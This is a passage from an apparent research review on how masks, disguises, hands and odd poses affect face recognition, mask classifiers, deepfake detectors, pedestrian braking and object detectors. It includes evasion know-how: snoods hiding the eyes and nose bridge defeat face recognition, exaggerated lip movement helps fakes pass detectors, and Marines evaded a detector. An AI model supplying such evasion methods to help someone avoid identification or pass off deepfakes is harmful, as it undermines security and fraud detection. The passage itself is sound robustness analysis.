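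Every program in the table did worse when the mask covered the nose, and some of the failures happened before the program compared any faces. NIST counted how often each program failed to produce a template, using 10,000 images of each kind of mask. For Deepglint's program, the rates were 0.2%, 1.2% and 3.1% as the mask rose. With the highest mask, about two-thirds of its failures happened because it had no template to compare, probably because it didn't find the face. If so, Deepglint's program, the best recogniser on masked faces, had a problem much like that of Facebook's detector, and both had more trouble when the nose was covered.

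Tests on edited photographs also can't measure how often a camera fails to get an image, because the pictures have already been taken. In live tests at the 2020 Biometric Technology Rally, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*, the camera failed to get an image in 6% of attempts with bare faces and 14% with masked ones. The software failed to find the face in a further 1% of masked cases. A recogniser's error rate on stored photographs can therefore be much lower than the whole system's failure rate on masked people.

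Masks also change how often a program mistakes one person for another. When only one of the two photographs showed a mask, most programs matched strangers slightly less often than when neither did. When both showed masks, Ngan and colleagues found in their November 2020 report that false matches were 10 to 100 times as frequent for most programs at the same threshold. This is presumably because two masked faces have a large area in common that doesn't help identify the wearer. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* gives the example of a phone that a stranger would be far more likely to unlock because its owner wore a mask in the saved image. Two programs, from Idemia and Pensees, however, kept their false match rates about constant.

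### Recognition after masks became common

A few developers of the 65 newer programs in the November report had cut their error rates on masked faces to a tenth of their previous level. Errors still rose when masks covered more of the nose. For the median new program, masks at the three heights, from lowest to highest, multiplied errors by about 6, 20 and 30. The largest relative improvement was for masks below the nose, which suggests that developers found it easier to do without the mouth than without the nose.

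NIST kept the test open, and later results were much better. Samsung SDS's *Brightics Visual Search Claims 6th Place in NIST FRVT "Face Mask Effects" Category* reports a 1.27% error rate for the company's program in September 2022. By December 2023, according to Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, the lowest error rate was 0.60% on masked pairs and 0.13% on unmasked pairs.

The 5% from 2020 and the 0.60% are not comparable enough to show that recognition became eight times better. The 5% was for the mask that covered most of the face, while Neurotechnology describes a test with five kinds of mask. The two companies also give different figures for the threshold. Samsung SDS says it was one false match in 100,000, and Neurotechnology says it was one in a million, which is a harder standard.

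It is safer to compare masked and unmasked faces at the same date. In 2020 a mask at the usual height multiplied the error of Deepglint's program by about six. In 2023 the best masked error was between four and five times the best unmasked one, and for Neurotechnology's program the ratio was 3.6 (0.75% against 0.21%). Recognisers had become much better at masked faces partly because they had become better at faces in general, so the proportional increase in error from a mask had shrunk less than it appears from the headline figures.

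### Disguises worn at a gate

NIST's masks all left the eyes visible. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) also covered other parts of the face, and filmed real people walking towards a camera. They first asked six product designers what a person could wear to avoid recognition, without discussing how the software worked. The designers produced 120 ideas, and the researchers narrowed these to 50 and tried them out on themselves.

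Nineteen ideas for evading face recognition worked against every combination of software and camera in the laboratory, and all of them hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose. Masks and false facial parts that left those areas visible failed. The researchers concluded that the recognisers needed the eyes and the bridge of the nose, but not the mouth and chin. This is direct evidence that hiding the mouth is not enough, at least for the open-source recognisers they used.

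They then made seven disguises for volunteers to wear. Three were snoods, fabric tubes that pull up over the face, made from tights printed with blobs, lines or crosses. The others were dusty safety goggles, glasses that shone light at the camera, a hat that lit the face with white light and a hat that lit it with moving colours. The team had weakened the glasses and the coloured hat to make them comfortable and practical, so those two probably had less effect than the original ideas would have had.

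Fourteen people first wore the disguises in a hall, in a corridor and at a simulated access gate. In the hall and the corridor, recognition was often poor whatever people wore, perhaps because of the lighting and the high cameras. The main test therefore took place at the gate, where the camera faced people directly and recognition was most likely to work.

Thirty-nine people each walked to the gate in 11 conditions: with a bare face, in each of the four simple disguises, and in each of the three lit disguises, once with the lights on and once with them off. The team ran the 429 clips through 54 configurations of the software, which combined three detectors, six recognisers and three ways of measuring how different two faces are. For each clip, the software identified the walker as the person it had recognised in the most frames.

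The paper divides the participants into white, brown and black groups. For each group and disguise, it reports the configuration that identified the most people:

| Worn at the gate | White (22 people) | Brown (9) | Black (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 89% | 88% |
| Hat with white light on | 55% | 78% | 75% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 56% | 50% |
| Goggles | 40% | 44% | 43% |
| Snood with blobs | 33% | 33% | 25% |
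| Snood with lines | 18% | 33% | 25% |

These percentages overstate how well the software would work in practice, because a real installation runs one configuration and can't switch to whichever suits a particular disguise. Several configurations identified nobody in a snood. In a regression using a single configuration, the snood with lines cut the odds of correct identification to about a twentieth of the odds for a bare face. The snood with blobs cut them to a tenth, and the snood with crosses and the goggles each cut them to a little under a quarter.

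The snoods were developed from the laboratory successes, all of which hid the eyes and the bridge of the nose, so they shouldn't be treated as a test of covering the lower face.

### Faces found but not identified

Petrelli and colleagues also counted the faces the software registered in the clips, which helps separate detection failures from recognition failures. For white participants in the snood with crosses, the best configuration registered 378 faces, compared with 391 for bare faces, and both configurations used the RetinaFace detector. The detector still found almost as many faces, but the share of people identified fell from 100% to 48%.

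Counts from different rows can't be compared directly, because each row reports the configuration that did best, and the detector and recogniser can differ. The snood with blobs had a count of just 6, but with a different detector and recogniser, so the drop doesn't show that detection almost totally failed. The count also depends on more than the detector. With RetinaFace and the same bare-faced clips, it ranged from 222 to 414 depending on the recogniser and the distance measure. When brown participants wore the snood with blobs, the best configuration registered 188 faces, compared with 186 for their bare faces with the same detector.

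A rerun with newer software in 2024 allows a better comparison, because the team reported one configuration throughout, the recogniser QMagFace with the detector MTCNN. They ran it once with only the 39 participants in the database and again after adding 3,000 other people. The results for white participants were:

| Worn at the gate | Faces registered (39 in database) | Identified, 39 in database | Identified, 3,000 added |
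|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 394 | 100% | 95% |
| Snood with crosses | 345 | 95% | 68% |
| Snood with blobs | 351 | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with lines | 361 | 62% | 20% |
| Goggles | 365 | 50% | 24% |

Nearly all of the damage from the snoods and goggles was to identification. They lowered the number of registered faces by only 7–12%, and part of that drop could come from people spending less time in front of the camera, since the hat with white light gave 428 faces, more than no disguise.

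With the small database, newer recognisers seemed to have largely solved the problem. For the snood with lines, the best configuration identified 18% of white participants in 2023 and 76% in 2024. Adding 3,000 people to the database undid most of this improvement for the disguises that hid the most, but barely affected results for bare faces. Petrelli and colleagues had already suggested that a few visible features may be enough to tell 39 people apart, but that more people share those features as the database grows. A test with a small database can therefore make a recogniser look much more tolerant of coverings than it would be with a police watchlist.

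The goggles are the most useful comparison for judging how much the mouth matters, because they leave it in full view. With the larger database, the recogniser identified 24% of white participants in goggles, about as few as in the snood with lines. NIST's best programs matched about 95% of people whose mouths and noses were both covered. The tests differ too much to compare these percentages directly, but both indicate that a good recogniser relies more on the area around the eyes than on the mouth.

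A failed identification may also produce the wrong name. In the 2023 tests, the software mistook white participants for one bearded man from India 55 times in the single condition where their faces were bare, and about 950 times across the ten conditions where they wore disguises, or about 95 times per condition. NIST found the opposite when one photograph was masked. One likely reason is that NIST compared each stranger with a single photograph, while the software at the gate compared each face with 39 people. When a covering lowers the right person's score, someone else in the database is more likely to score highest.

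### Differences between ethnic groups

Coverings might affect some groups more than others, but the evidence is limited. In both of their 2020 reports, Ngan and colleagues postponed breaking down the results by group until developers had submitted programs that handled masks better. Petrelli and colleagues did report results by group, but they tested so few people that one person changes the result by 12.5 percentage points in the black group, 11 in the brown group and 4.5 in the white group.

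Their clearest example is the hat with white light, which they argue washed out the features of white faces and made black faces easier to recognise. The claim about white faces fits the 2023 results, in which the number of white participants identified fell from 22 to 12. But the best configuration identified seven of the eight black participants without a disguise and six with the light on, so the light made black faces slightly harder to recognise or had no effect.

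The gaps were larger in later results. With 3,000 people added to the database, the recogniser identified 75% of brown participants in the snood with lines, compared with 20% of white and 12% of black participants. The pattern may interact with skin tone, but this was only one of several disguises, and the order was different for goggles. In those, the recogniser identified 24% of white, 12% of black and 11% of brown participants.

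In both years, the regression gave brown participants the best odds of a correct identification and white participants the worst. But it can't show whether a particular disguise harmed one group more than another, because it estimated only one overall effect for each group and one for each disguise. Its p-values are also too small to have come from 429 clips, so it must have treated frames or faces as separate observations. Many frames of the same person are much weaker evidence than the same number of different people.

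The groups differed in other ways too. The white participants were mostly university colleagues aged 23 to 76, while the brown participants were students from India and the black participants were students from Nigeria, all aged 25 to 35. The original database also contained more white faces for the software to confuse with one another. Even without disguises, the hardest person to identify in each group was five to eight times as hard to identify as the easiest. With that much variation between individuals, two groups of eight or nine could differ widely by chance.

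NIST's collections would be better for testing whether a mask itself reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Neurotechnology describes them as covering more than 100 countries, though unevenly, and the border photographs alone show over a million people. For this test, software could draw the same mask on thousands of faces from each group.

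## Classifiers that judge a face by its mouth

Good face recognisers rely more on the area around the eyes than on the mouth, but some programs that judge other things about a face depend heavily on the mouth. This makes sense for expression classifiers, since a smile is mostly a movement of the mouth. For programs that detect masks or faked videos, the mouth is only a proxy for what they are meant to detect. A mask classifier may treat a missing mouth as proof of a mask, and fake-video detectors tend to give real people a higher fake score when their mouths are still.

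### Expressions with the mouth hidden

Dapogny, Bailly and Dubuisson (2016), in *Confidence-Weighted Local Expression Predictions for Occlusion Handling in Expression Recognition*, trained programs to sort photographs of faces into neutral and seven expressions. The photographs showed 123 people posing in a laboratory. One program was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each apply yes-or-no tests to the picture and then vote for an expression. Its trees could use any part of the face. It classified 91.5% of the uncovered faces correctly, but only 25.4% when the experimenters covered the mouth with a patch of visual noise. A quarter of the pictures showed neutral faces, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have done about as well.

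More than 90% of the features that the trees tested first were around the mouth. Dapogny and colleagues then built a second forest in which each tree could use only a random patch covering about a tenth of the face. A tree given only the eyebrows, for example, had to learn from them alone. Although this forest had to use weaker cues, it did slightly better than the first on uncovered faces, at 93.4%.

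They also gave less weight to votes from parts of the face that looked abnormal. For this they trained a network to compress and then reconstruct small pieces of uncovered faces. Such a network reconstructs a covering badly, and a bad reconstruction lowers the confidence α in that part of the face. The probability of expression l is

p(l) = Σ α Z p(l | τ) / Σ α Z

The program divides the face into small triangles τ, and the sums run over these triangles. For each triangle, p(l | τ) is the share of votes for l from the trees that use it, and Z is the total weight of those votes. With the mouth hidden, this version got 67.1% right. Dapogny and colleagues give 30.3% for a 2014 method also trained only on uncovered faces. That method was tested on faces covered with plain black boxes, which they consider easier than noise.

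The visible part of the face therefore contained enough information to classify at least two-thirds of the pictures. About 42 of the 66 percentage points that the first forest lost came from how it had learned to use the face, and the rest may have been lost because only the mouth carried some of the information. However, all these forests need the positions of facial points such as the corners of the lips, and a covering can make the software misplace them, so some of the first forest's loss may come from misplaced points elsewhere on the face.

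Whether the mouth matters more than the eyes depends on the expression. *Py-Feat*, a paper on a free toolkit for analysing faces, reports tests with a black patch over the eyes, the nose or the mouth. Hiding the mouth worsened the detection of happiness, disgust and neutral faces, while hiding the eyes worsened the detection of anger, fear, sadness and surprise. Two studies could therefore disagree about which region matters more just because one used more smiling faces and the other more angry ones. The toolkit's face detectors also missed many more faces when the patch covered the nose. This supports the suspicion, raised by the scarf tests on Facebook's detector, that the nose itself matters and not only the other parts a scarf hides.

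People also find some expressions harder to read on a covered face, and since the 1920s psychologists have studied which parts of the face they need to see. In their survey *Facial Expression Analysis under Partial Occlusion*, Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2018) note that the most thorough comparison they found, from 2008, showed that covering affected programs and people in broadly similar ways. They add that most experiments used a few kinds of artificial covering. Dapogny and colleagues tried their method on real hands and accessories in only a handful of example pictures, so the 67.1% applies to noise patches.

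### When a hand passes for a mask

Developers usually train a mask classifier on two groups of photographs, bare faces and masked faces. Checking whether the mouth and nose are visible separates these groups just as accurately as checking for a mask. A classifier that learns to check only for a visible mouth and nose may report a mask when someone covers them with a hand.

Some programs are designed to detect masks by checking whether the mouth is visible. *Real-time Face Mask Detection in Video Data* (2021) describes one by Adnane Cabani and colleagues that searches a detected face for a nose and a mouth. If it finds a mouth, it reports no mask. If it finds a nose but no mouth, it reports a badly worn mask, and if it finds neither, it reports a properly worn one. It therefore also reports a properly worn mask when a hand covers both the nose and the mouth.

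In *Making the Mask Classifier*, a hobbyist describes a program that seems to have learned from about 12,000 images to judge a face by its mouth. It scored 97.6% on held-out images, but it also reported a mask when people covered their faces with other objects or turned their heads. The bare faces in its training set came from a collection of celebrity photographs, in which people mostly face the camera, while the masked faces came from a web search and showed many more angles. The hobbyist suspects that the program learned to associate masks with both covered mouths and turned heads. Both mistakes fit this explanation, but nobody tested it.

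*FaceMask*, which presents a set of mask photographs, also warns that faces behind scarves, neckbands or other objects may receive high mask scores. An obvious remedy is to add unmasked faces with covered mouths to the training images, so that a hidden mouth no longer predicts a mask label. *Multistage Framework for Automatic Face Mask Detection Using Deep Learning* puts faces with other coverings in the unmasked class for this reason. *Computer vision-based approach to detect fatigue driving and face mask* reports too few covered faces in a public set of 5,988 images, so the researchers made some of their own. *Fused Deep Neural Network based Transfer Learning in Occluded Face Classification* (2022) labels hands, scarves, other objects and medical masks separately, but has only 275 images of hands and 125 of scarves, compared with more than 3,800 of masks.

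There seems to be no published figure for how often classifiers mistake a hand for a mask, with or without these additions, and the usual accuracy figures can't supply one. *Sophisticated face mask dataset* (Ul Haque and Wani, 2024) includes 746 "complex" faces among its 4,746 unmasked ones, and shows one picture in which its best model correctly labels a face behind a hand as unmasked. Another of its models, ResNet-50, recognised 97% of 350 unmasked test faces, so it got about ten wrong. If the test images had the same mix as the full set, about 55 of them were complex. All ten errors could have been among those 55, so the model could have failed on almost a fifth of the complex faces while still scoring 97% overall.

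*Unconstrained face mask and face-hand interaction datasets* (Eyiokur, Ekenel and Waibel, 2022) offers the images that come closest to what is needed to test whether mask classifiers mistake hands for masks. The images were collected to help prevent the spread of COVID-19, partly by detecting when people touched their faces. One collection has 21,816 faces labelled as masked, unmasked or badly masked, and the other has about 30,000 faces, roughly a third of them with a hand touching the face. Eyiokur and colleagues trained classifiers separately on each collection, and the best reached 98.2% accuracy for masks and 93.4% for hands. A system that runs both on the same face could treat a "mask" as doubtful whenever it also finds a hand there. However, the paper doesn't report how the mask classifier did on unmasked faces with a hand over the mouth.

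Maps of which parts of the picture influenced the mask classifier highlighted mainly the nose and mouth. A mask covers that area, so the classifier would depend on it whether it had learned to respond to cloth or to a missing mouth. The maps therefore can't show which rule it learned.

Their tests on other collections suggest that a mask classifier doesn't always learn to treat a missing mouth as the sign of a mask. They trained two models on bare faces and on faces with masks drawn by software, then tested them on real photographs. Accuracy was about 51% on their own collection, where 49% of the faces are unmasked, and 19–20% on another, where 18% are. A model would score about the same by calling nearly every face unmasked. If the models did this, they had learned what a drawn mask looks like and missed real masks, even though real masks hide the mouth just as well.

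### Real people who stop talking

A deepfake is an image or video in which software has replaced or altered someone's face. Despite its name, a deepfake detector is a classifier that scores how likely a face is to be fake. In *When Stillness Looks Fake*, Cascone, Cascone and colleagues (2026) tested 16 publicly released deepfake detectors on real videos and found that they tend to give a person a higher fake score when that person stops talking.

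The videos came from three collections of real conversations: Seamless Interaction (99 people), RealTalk (937) and AMI (124). The team cut them into four-second clips. In a talking clip, the person spoke at least 85% of the time. A silent clip had no speech from the person during the clip or for a second before or after it, though they could still smile, laugh or nod.

Comparing clips of different people would mix up the effect of silence with differences in faces, cameras and lighting. Cascone and colleagues therefore compared each person only with themselves. They paired every silent clip of a person with every talking clip of the same person and counted how often the silent one had the higher fake score:

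A = (100 / N) Σₚ [ 1 / (Lₚ × Tₚ) × Σᵢ Σⱼ h(sᵢ, sⱼ) ]

N is the number of people, and Lₚ and Tₚ are the numbers of silent and talking clips of person p. The function h is 1 if the silent clip's score sᵢ is higher than the talking clip's score sⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. For example, if one person's silent clips score 0.6 and 0.3 and their talking clips score 0.4 and 0.2, the silent clip scores higher in three of the four pairs, so this person's result is 75. A detector whose scores were unaffected by talking would average about 50.

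| Detector | Judges several frames together | Seamless | RealTalk | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealForensics | Yes | 87.9 | 86.2 | 77.2 |
| TALL | Yes | 75.6 | 77.8 | 71.8 |
| DFD-FCG | Yes | 74.6 | 76.3 | 62.5 |
| GenD-CLIP | No | 58.1 | 65.0 | 53.5 |
| FTCN | Yes | 58.8 | 52.3 | 60.4 |

All 16 detectors scored clearly above 50 on RealTalk, while 14 did on Seamless and 14 on AMI. RealTalk's labels came partly from software that uses lip movement to decide who is speaking, which could have exaggerated the effect. The labels for Seamless and AMI came from sound recordings and transcripts, so the effect doesn't depend on that software.

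The difference also produces false alarms. When Cascone and colleagues set each detector's threshold on the RealTalk videos, the median detector called 7.4% of the silent clips and 2.8% of the talking clips fake, although every clip was real.

Detectors that combine several frames generally showed the effect most strongly. DFD-FCG has one part that analyzes single frames and another that analyzes changes between them. On Seamless, the single-frame part alone showed no clear effect. A photograph of a silent person can look much like one taken between two words, but a few seconds of video clearly show whether the person is talking.

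### Changing only the lips

Silent people differ from talking people in more than their lips. To measure the lips separately, Cascone and colleagues computed how fast the opening between them changes:

M = log [ fps / (T − 1) × Σ |aₜ₊₁ − aₜ| ]

Here aₜ is the area of the mouth opening in frame t, scaled to the size of the face, T is the number of frames and fps is the frame rate. Adjusting for M removed a median of 67% of the gap between silent and talking scores on RealTalk, 61% on Seamless and 49% on AMI. Even among silent clips, 11 of the 15 detectors that could be assessed on RealTalk gave higher fake scores when the mouth moved less. Some detectors also responded to head movement.

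These results are correlations, so the team also edited the mouth directly. They reanimated only the lips in more than 5,000 fake videos, using movements from a real video of the same person. In one version the lips stayed still, in another they moved normally, and in a third they moved twice as much, which was still within the range of real speech. The head movements and the editing software were the same in all three versions. The experiment used DFD-FCG and TALL, two detectors whose scores followed lip movement in all three conversation collections, so other detectors might react less.

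| Lip movement in the fake | Fakes caught by DFD-FCG | Fakes caught by TALL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 72.3% |
| Normal | 77.8% | 49.8% |
| Doubled | 50.3% | 29.0% |

Detection rates with normal mouth movement were close to those for the original fakes, so the editing itself probably had little effect. Doubling the normal movement lowered DFD-FCG's detection rate by about 27 percentage points and TALL's by about 21. The drop was larger between a still mouth and doubled movement, at about 43 points for each detector.

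The detectors still caught most of the fakes when the lips were motionless but as wide open as in the version with doubled movement, so they were responding to the movement rather than to the look of an open mouth. Doubling the lip movement also made the detectors accept more of the real videos they had wrongly called fake. DFD-FCG accepted 73% of them and TALL 32%, compared with 24% and 2.5% when the lips were not edited.

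Cascone and colleagues' experiment shows that a detector can depend strongly on what the mouth does. They moved the mouth but didn't cover it, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a mask or hand. A mask hides lip movement, so these detectors might treat a talking person in a mask like a silent person and give a real video a higher fake score. But a mask also adds edges and texture, and it may shift as the jaw moves, which could raise or lower the score. Comparing scores for videos of the same people talking with and without masks would show which happens.

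### A training set with few still mouths

All 16 detectors had learned from the real videos in FaceForensics++, a collection of 1,000 real YouTube videos and 4,000 fakes made with four methods. Cascone and colleagues found two regularities in the collection that together make a still mouth look suspicious.

In the typical fake clip, the opening between the lips changed 79% as fast as in the typical real clip. Three of the four methods used to make the fakes reduced lip movement noticeably, but FaceSwap, which doesn't regenerate the mouth, hardly changed it. If real and fake clips are given equal total weight, fakes make up 67% of the clips with the least lip movement (the lowest 2%) and 21% of those with the most.

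The other pattern is that the real videos mostly show people talking. Only about ten of the 2,142 real training clips had as little lip movement as a typical silent clip from RealTalk. A detector trained on this collection therefore has almost no examples of real people listening quietly, much as a face detector trained on bare faces has none of masked faces.

To test whether the fakes cause the fault, the team retrained DFD-FCG on the same real videos but with different fakes. The within-person measure on RealTalk was between 76.6 and 78.4 with fakes from any one of the three methods that reduce lip movement. It was 51.6 with FaceSwap fakes alone, which is almost no effect. Because FaceSwap differs from the other methods in more than lip movement, the team then kept all four methods and chose fakes by how well they preserved lip movement. Training on the fakes with the most reduced movement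 gave 79.5, and those that best preserved it gave 70.2.

This is good evidence that the fakes influenced the fault in DFD-FCG, though fakes with reduced lip movement may also have had other visible flaws. The 70.2 that remained after retraining with the most faithful fakes is consistent with the shortage of quiet real people, which retraining didn't change. Cascone and colleagues didn't retrain the other 15 detectors.

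### Why the test set hid the fault

Developers commonly test deepfake detectors on other videos from FaceForensics++. The test fakes come from the same four methods as the training fakes, and the real people are again mostly talking, so using lip movement raises a detector's score.

Cascone and colleagues showed how little the test can reveal by changing only the last step of eight detectors. Before that step, a detector has turned the video into a list of numbers x, from which it computes its score s₀(x). The team subtracted a correction:

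s(x) = s₀(x) − w · (x − μ)

The vector μ is the average of x over the FaceForensics++ training videos. The team chose w to cancel the average difference between silent and talking clips of the same person. For seven of the eight detectors, this brought the within-person measure to between 45 and 55. The measure for RealForensics fell from 86.2 to 47.1.

On the FaceForensics++ test, seven of the eight detectors' AUC, the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real video, changed by no more than 0.12 percentage points. That is about as much as it changed when the team trained DFD-FCG twice with the same recipe. Developers therefore could not use this test to tell a version with the fault from one without it. The team also trained 285 alternative last steps for each detector on FaceForensics++ alone. For every detector, the version with the best test result still had the fault.

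### Correcting the scores

To choose w in that experiment, the team had to know who was talking in each clip. They also tried a correction that needs only the measured lip movement M. For each detector, they chose w to remove the link between M and the score within each person, while changing the scores on FaceForensics++ as little as possible. They fitted the correction on 1,848 clips of 323 people from RealTalk and applied it to 14 of the 16 detectors. They couldn't use it on VLAForge, whose last step is not a simple weighted sum, or on FTCN, which doesn't always compute the same numbers x from the same video.

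The correction lowered the median detector's within-person measure from 65.7 to 49.3 on 290 other people from RealTalk. It lowered the median AUC on two standard tests by only 0.05 points on FaceForensics++ and 0.20 on Celeb-DF v2.

The correction worked less well on other collections. It brought only three of the 14 detectors to between 45 and 55 on Seamless, and six on AMI. One detector went from 68.9 to 29.5 on AMI, so it now gave talking people the higher fake scores. A developer would probably have to refit the correction for each new kind of video.

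Balanced rankings didn't guarantee equal false alarm rates either. On the new people from RealTalk, the median gap between the rates for silent and talking clips shrank from 10.6 to 3.9 percentage points. But eight detectors still had a clear gap, because some silent clips kept very high scores.

After the correction, all 14 detectors caught fewer of the fakes that the team had made by copying the movements of silent people. The median loss was 7.7 points for fakes made with one method and 8.9 for those made with another. Low lip movement had helped the detectors catch these fakes, and the correction removed that cue. Cascone and colleagues expect that removing the fault at its source will take real training videos that cover the full range of lip movement, including videos of people who are just listening.

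### Fakes that change one part of a face

A deepfake detector that relies on the mouth could miss a fake that leaves the mouth alone. Reddy and Das (2026), in *RLDF*, built a test in which only part of the face is fake. They made complete face swaps with eight methods, then pasted one region of the swapped face onto the original picture with a soft edge. The regions were the eyes, eyebrows, nose and mouth, three combinations of these, and the full face. They made about two million fake images this way and tested 12 existing detectors on some of them.

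*RLDF* reports that the detectors' AUC dropped by 10.5% on these fakes, but its results don't show a general drop. Nine of the 12 detectors did better on the new test than on five older collections of deepfakes, and their average AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.76. DFD-FCG was one of the three that did worse, falling from 0.82 to 0.78.

The new test may be easier than the older collections in one important respect, because Reddy and Das made it with videos from FaceForensics++, the dataset the detectors had trained on, while the older collections contain other videos. The soft edges of the pasted regions may also give the fakes away. A fair test of how much harder partial fakes are to detect would compare a swapped mouth with a full swap of the same face by the same method. The overall scores combine all eight regions, so they don't show whether detectors miss fake eyes more often than fake mouths.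 The detectors also judged single images, so the test can't show how much they would have relied on lip movement.

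## People and objects that look unlike the training data

A detector can also miss people and objects even when nothing covers them. This can happen when a person moves or dresses in a way that the training images didn't show, or when an object appears at an odd angle or in an unexpected place. Often, something covers the target in these cases too.

### Marines who did not walk

A well-known example comes from Squad X, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which aimed in part to detect people approaching a squad in a city. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, tells the story in the book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose summarised it in January 2023 in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

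A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to reach the robot and touch it without being detected. Phil Root, a deputy director at DARPA, told Scharre that the system detected none of the eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another held a fir tree in front of himself.

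Root's story makes his own agency's system look bad, so the outcome is probably true in outline. But the story is only his recollection, and no published data support it. We don't know how often the system detected Marines who walked up to it without tricks on the seventh day. If it missed many of them too, the tricks mattered less than they seem to. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't reflect what AI could do by 2023.

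The tricks also tested different things. Somersaulting doesn't hide the body, so anyone watching would have seen a person throughout. A box over two crouching men hides nearly all of them, and a detector that processes single images might be right to report no person. People can tell someone is inside because the box is moving.

Root remarked that a walking person looks different from a standing one, so the system may have relied on gait. It may instead have relied on the upright outline of a body. Somersaulting and crawling under a box change both, so the trial can't show which mattered. Testing a Marine standing still in the open could have helped separate the two, because the outline would have been present without the gait.

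Newer detectors still have trouble with objects in unusual orientations. The *ContextShift* benchmark took single objects in ordinary photographs, rotated them, and filled in the background where they had been. Across five detectors, misses of the rotated objects rose by 94% on average, and by at least 62% for every detector. Moving an object elsewhere in the same picture reduced the number of detections by only 9%, compared with 30% for rotation.

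Pedestrians behind obstacles also remain hard to detect. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) shows street scenes in which a comparison detector responds weakly or not at all to partly visible people. Its developers chose these scenes to show the benefits of their own method, so the scenes don't indicate how common such misses are.

### Reflective strips and automatic braking

Many cars now brake automatically when their sensors detect a pedestrian ahead. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested three 2023 models at night: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 40 km/h (25 mph) toward an adult-sized dummy crossing the road.

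The dummy wore one of four outfits: a black sweatshirt and trousers, a reflective jacket with black trousers, the black outfit with reflective strips added to the limbs and joints, or a white outfit. The strips formed a pattern similar to the one on road workers' clothing. Light towers lit the crossing at 0, 10 or 20 lux. US federal guidance recommends 20 lux.

Kidd works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each combination with low beams:

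| Car | Light on the crossing | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
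| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the CX-5 in 88%. The Forester hit it once, in 2% of its runs. These percentages are consistent with about 50 runs per car, or roughly four for each combination, so small differences in the table mean little.

The zeros for reflective strips are a different matter. At 20 lux, the CX-5 lost 84% of its speed when the dummy wore plain black, and none when it wore the same black clothes with strips on them. The CR-V went from 39% to none. Since the clothes underneath were the same, the strips themselves must have stopped these two cars from braking. (On an unlit road the CR-V didn't brake for any outfit with its low beams on, so those runs reveal nothing about the strips.)

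The strips have the opposite effect on human drivers. Kidd explains that when strips mark the joints and limbs, drivers quickly recognise the moving pattern as a person. Unlike the clothing patterns that researchers compute to defeat a detector, the strips cover very little of the body and aren't meant to hide anybody, but two of the three cars responded as if nobody was there.

It isn't clear why, but Kidd and Spivey suggest that the sensors may be inadequate or that the detection software may be too brittle to handle the varied appearance of pedestrians at night. For example, bright reflections could overwhelm a camera, or a detector trained mostly on people in ordinary clothes might not recognise moving bright bands. The experiment measured braking rather than detector scores, so a car may even have detected something but failed to treat it as a pedestrian in its path.

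Poor visibility can't fully explain the failures. When the dummy wore white, the CR-V slowed by 95% at 10 lux but only 62% at 20 lux, and the CX-5 also did slightly worse in the brighter light. But when the dummy wore black on an unlit road, high beams helped, raising the CR-V's speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the CX-5's from 30% to 68%.

The Forester's results show that a car already on sale could cope with the strips. They also fit its "superior" rating in IIHS's standard night test, but the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the same test. The dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so a good rating was weak evidence of how a car would perform with other clothes. IIHS noted in January 2025 that carmakers were already working on night-time performance. Road workers usually wear the strips on bright orange or yellow clothing rather than black, and IIHS called for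 tests of the actual equipment.

### Which parts matter for which objects

When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out parts of objects to see which ones AlexNet relied on, they tested 105 kinds of part. They measured a part's importance as the average fall in the score for the right object:

δ = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − sᵢ′)

N is the number of images that contain the part, sᵢ is the score on image i, and sᵢ′ is the score on the same image with the part blacked out.

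The network did not always rely on similar parts to detect similar objects. The wing was important for birds, and the head for cats. The torso was very important for horses and cows but much less so for cats and dogs. The researchers suggest that this is partly because there are many close-ups of pets, and partly because the network relies on parts that look much the same from one animal to the next. Horses' torsos are alike, while dogs' torsos vary a great deal with breed and size.

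Under both explanations, the torso should matter little for dogs, so these results can't distinguish between them. Developers could test them by training one network on close-ups of dogs and another on full-length pictures of the same breeds. If the torso mattered much more to the second network, that would support the explanation based on what the photographs show.

The features that matter most to a network don't always match a part with a name. People looked at what activated the most important filters for each kind of object. About 40% of these filters responded to a recognisable part, such as a wheel. Another 30% responded to something else people could describe, usually a piece of a part or several parts together. For 18%, people could find no common theme. Covering the parts a person would list could therefore miss some of what the network relies on.

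About 4% of these important filters responded to the background. Blacking out pieces of the object can't measure that kind of dependence.

### Evidence outside the object

*ContextShift* measures the effect of an object's surroundings by replacing them and leaving the object unchanged. The main test used photographs containing one object each, from 30 classes such as vehicles, animals and furniture. Its developers moved each object onto a natural scene in which software had found no other objects. All the detectors used a threshold of 0.25.

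| Detector | Change in misses | Change in false alarms | Change in all detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% |
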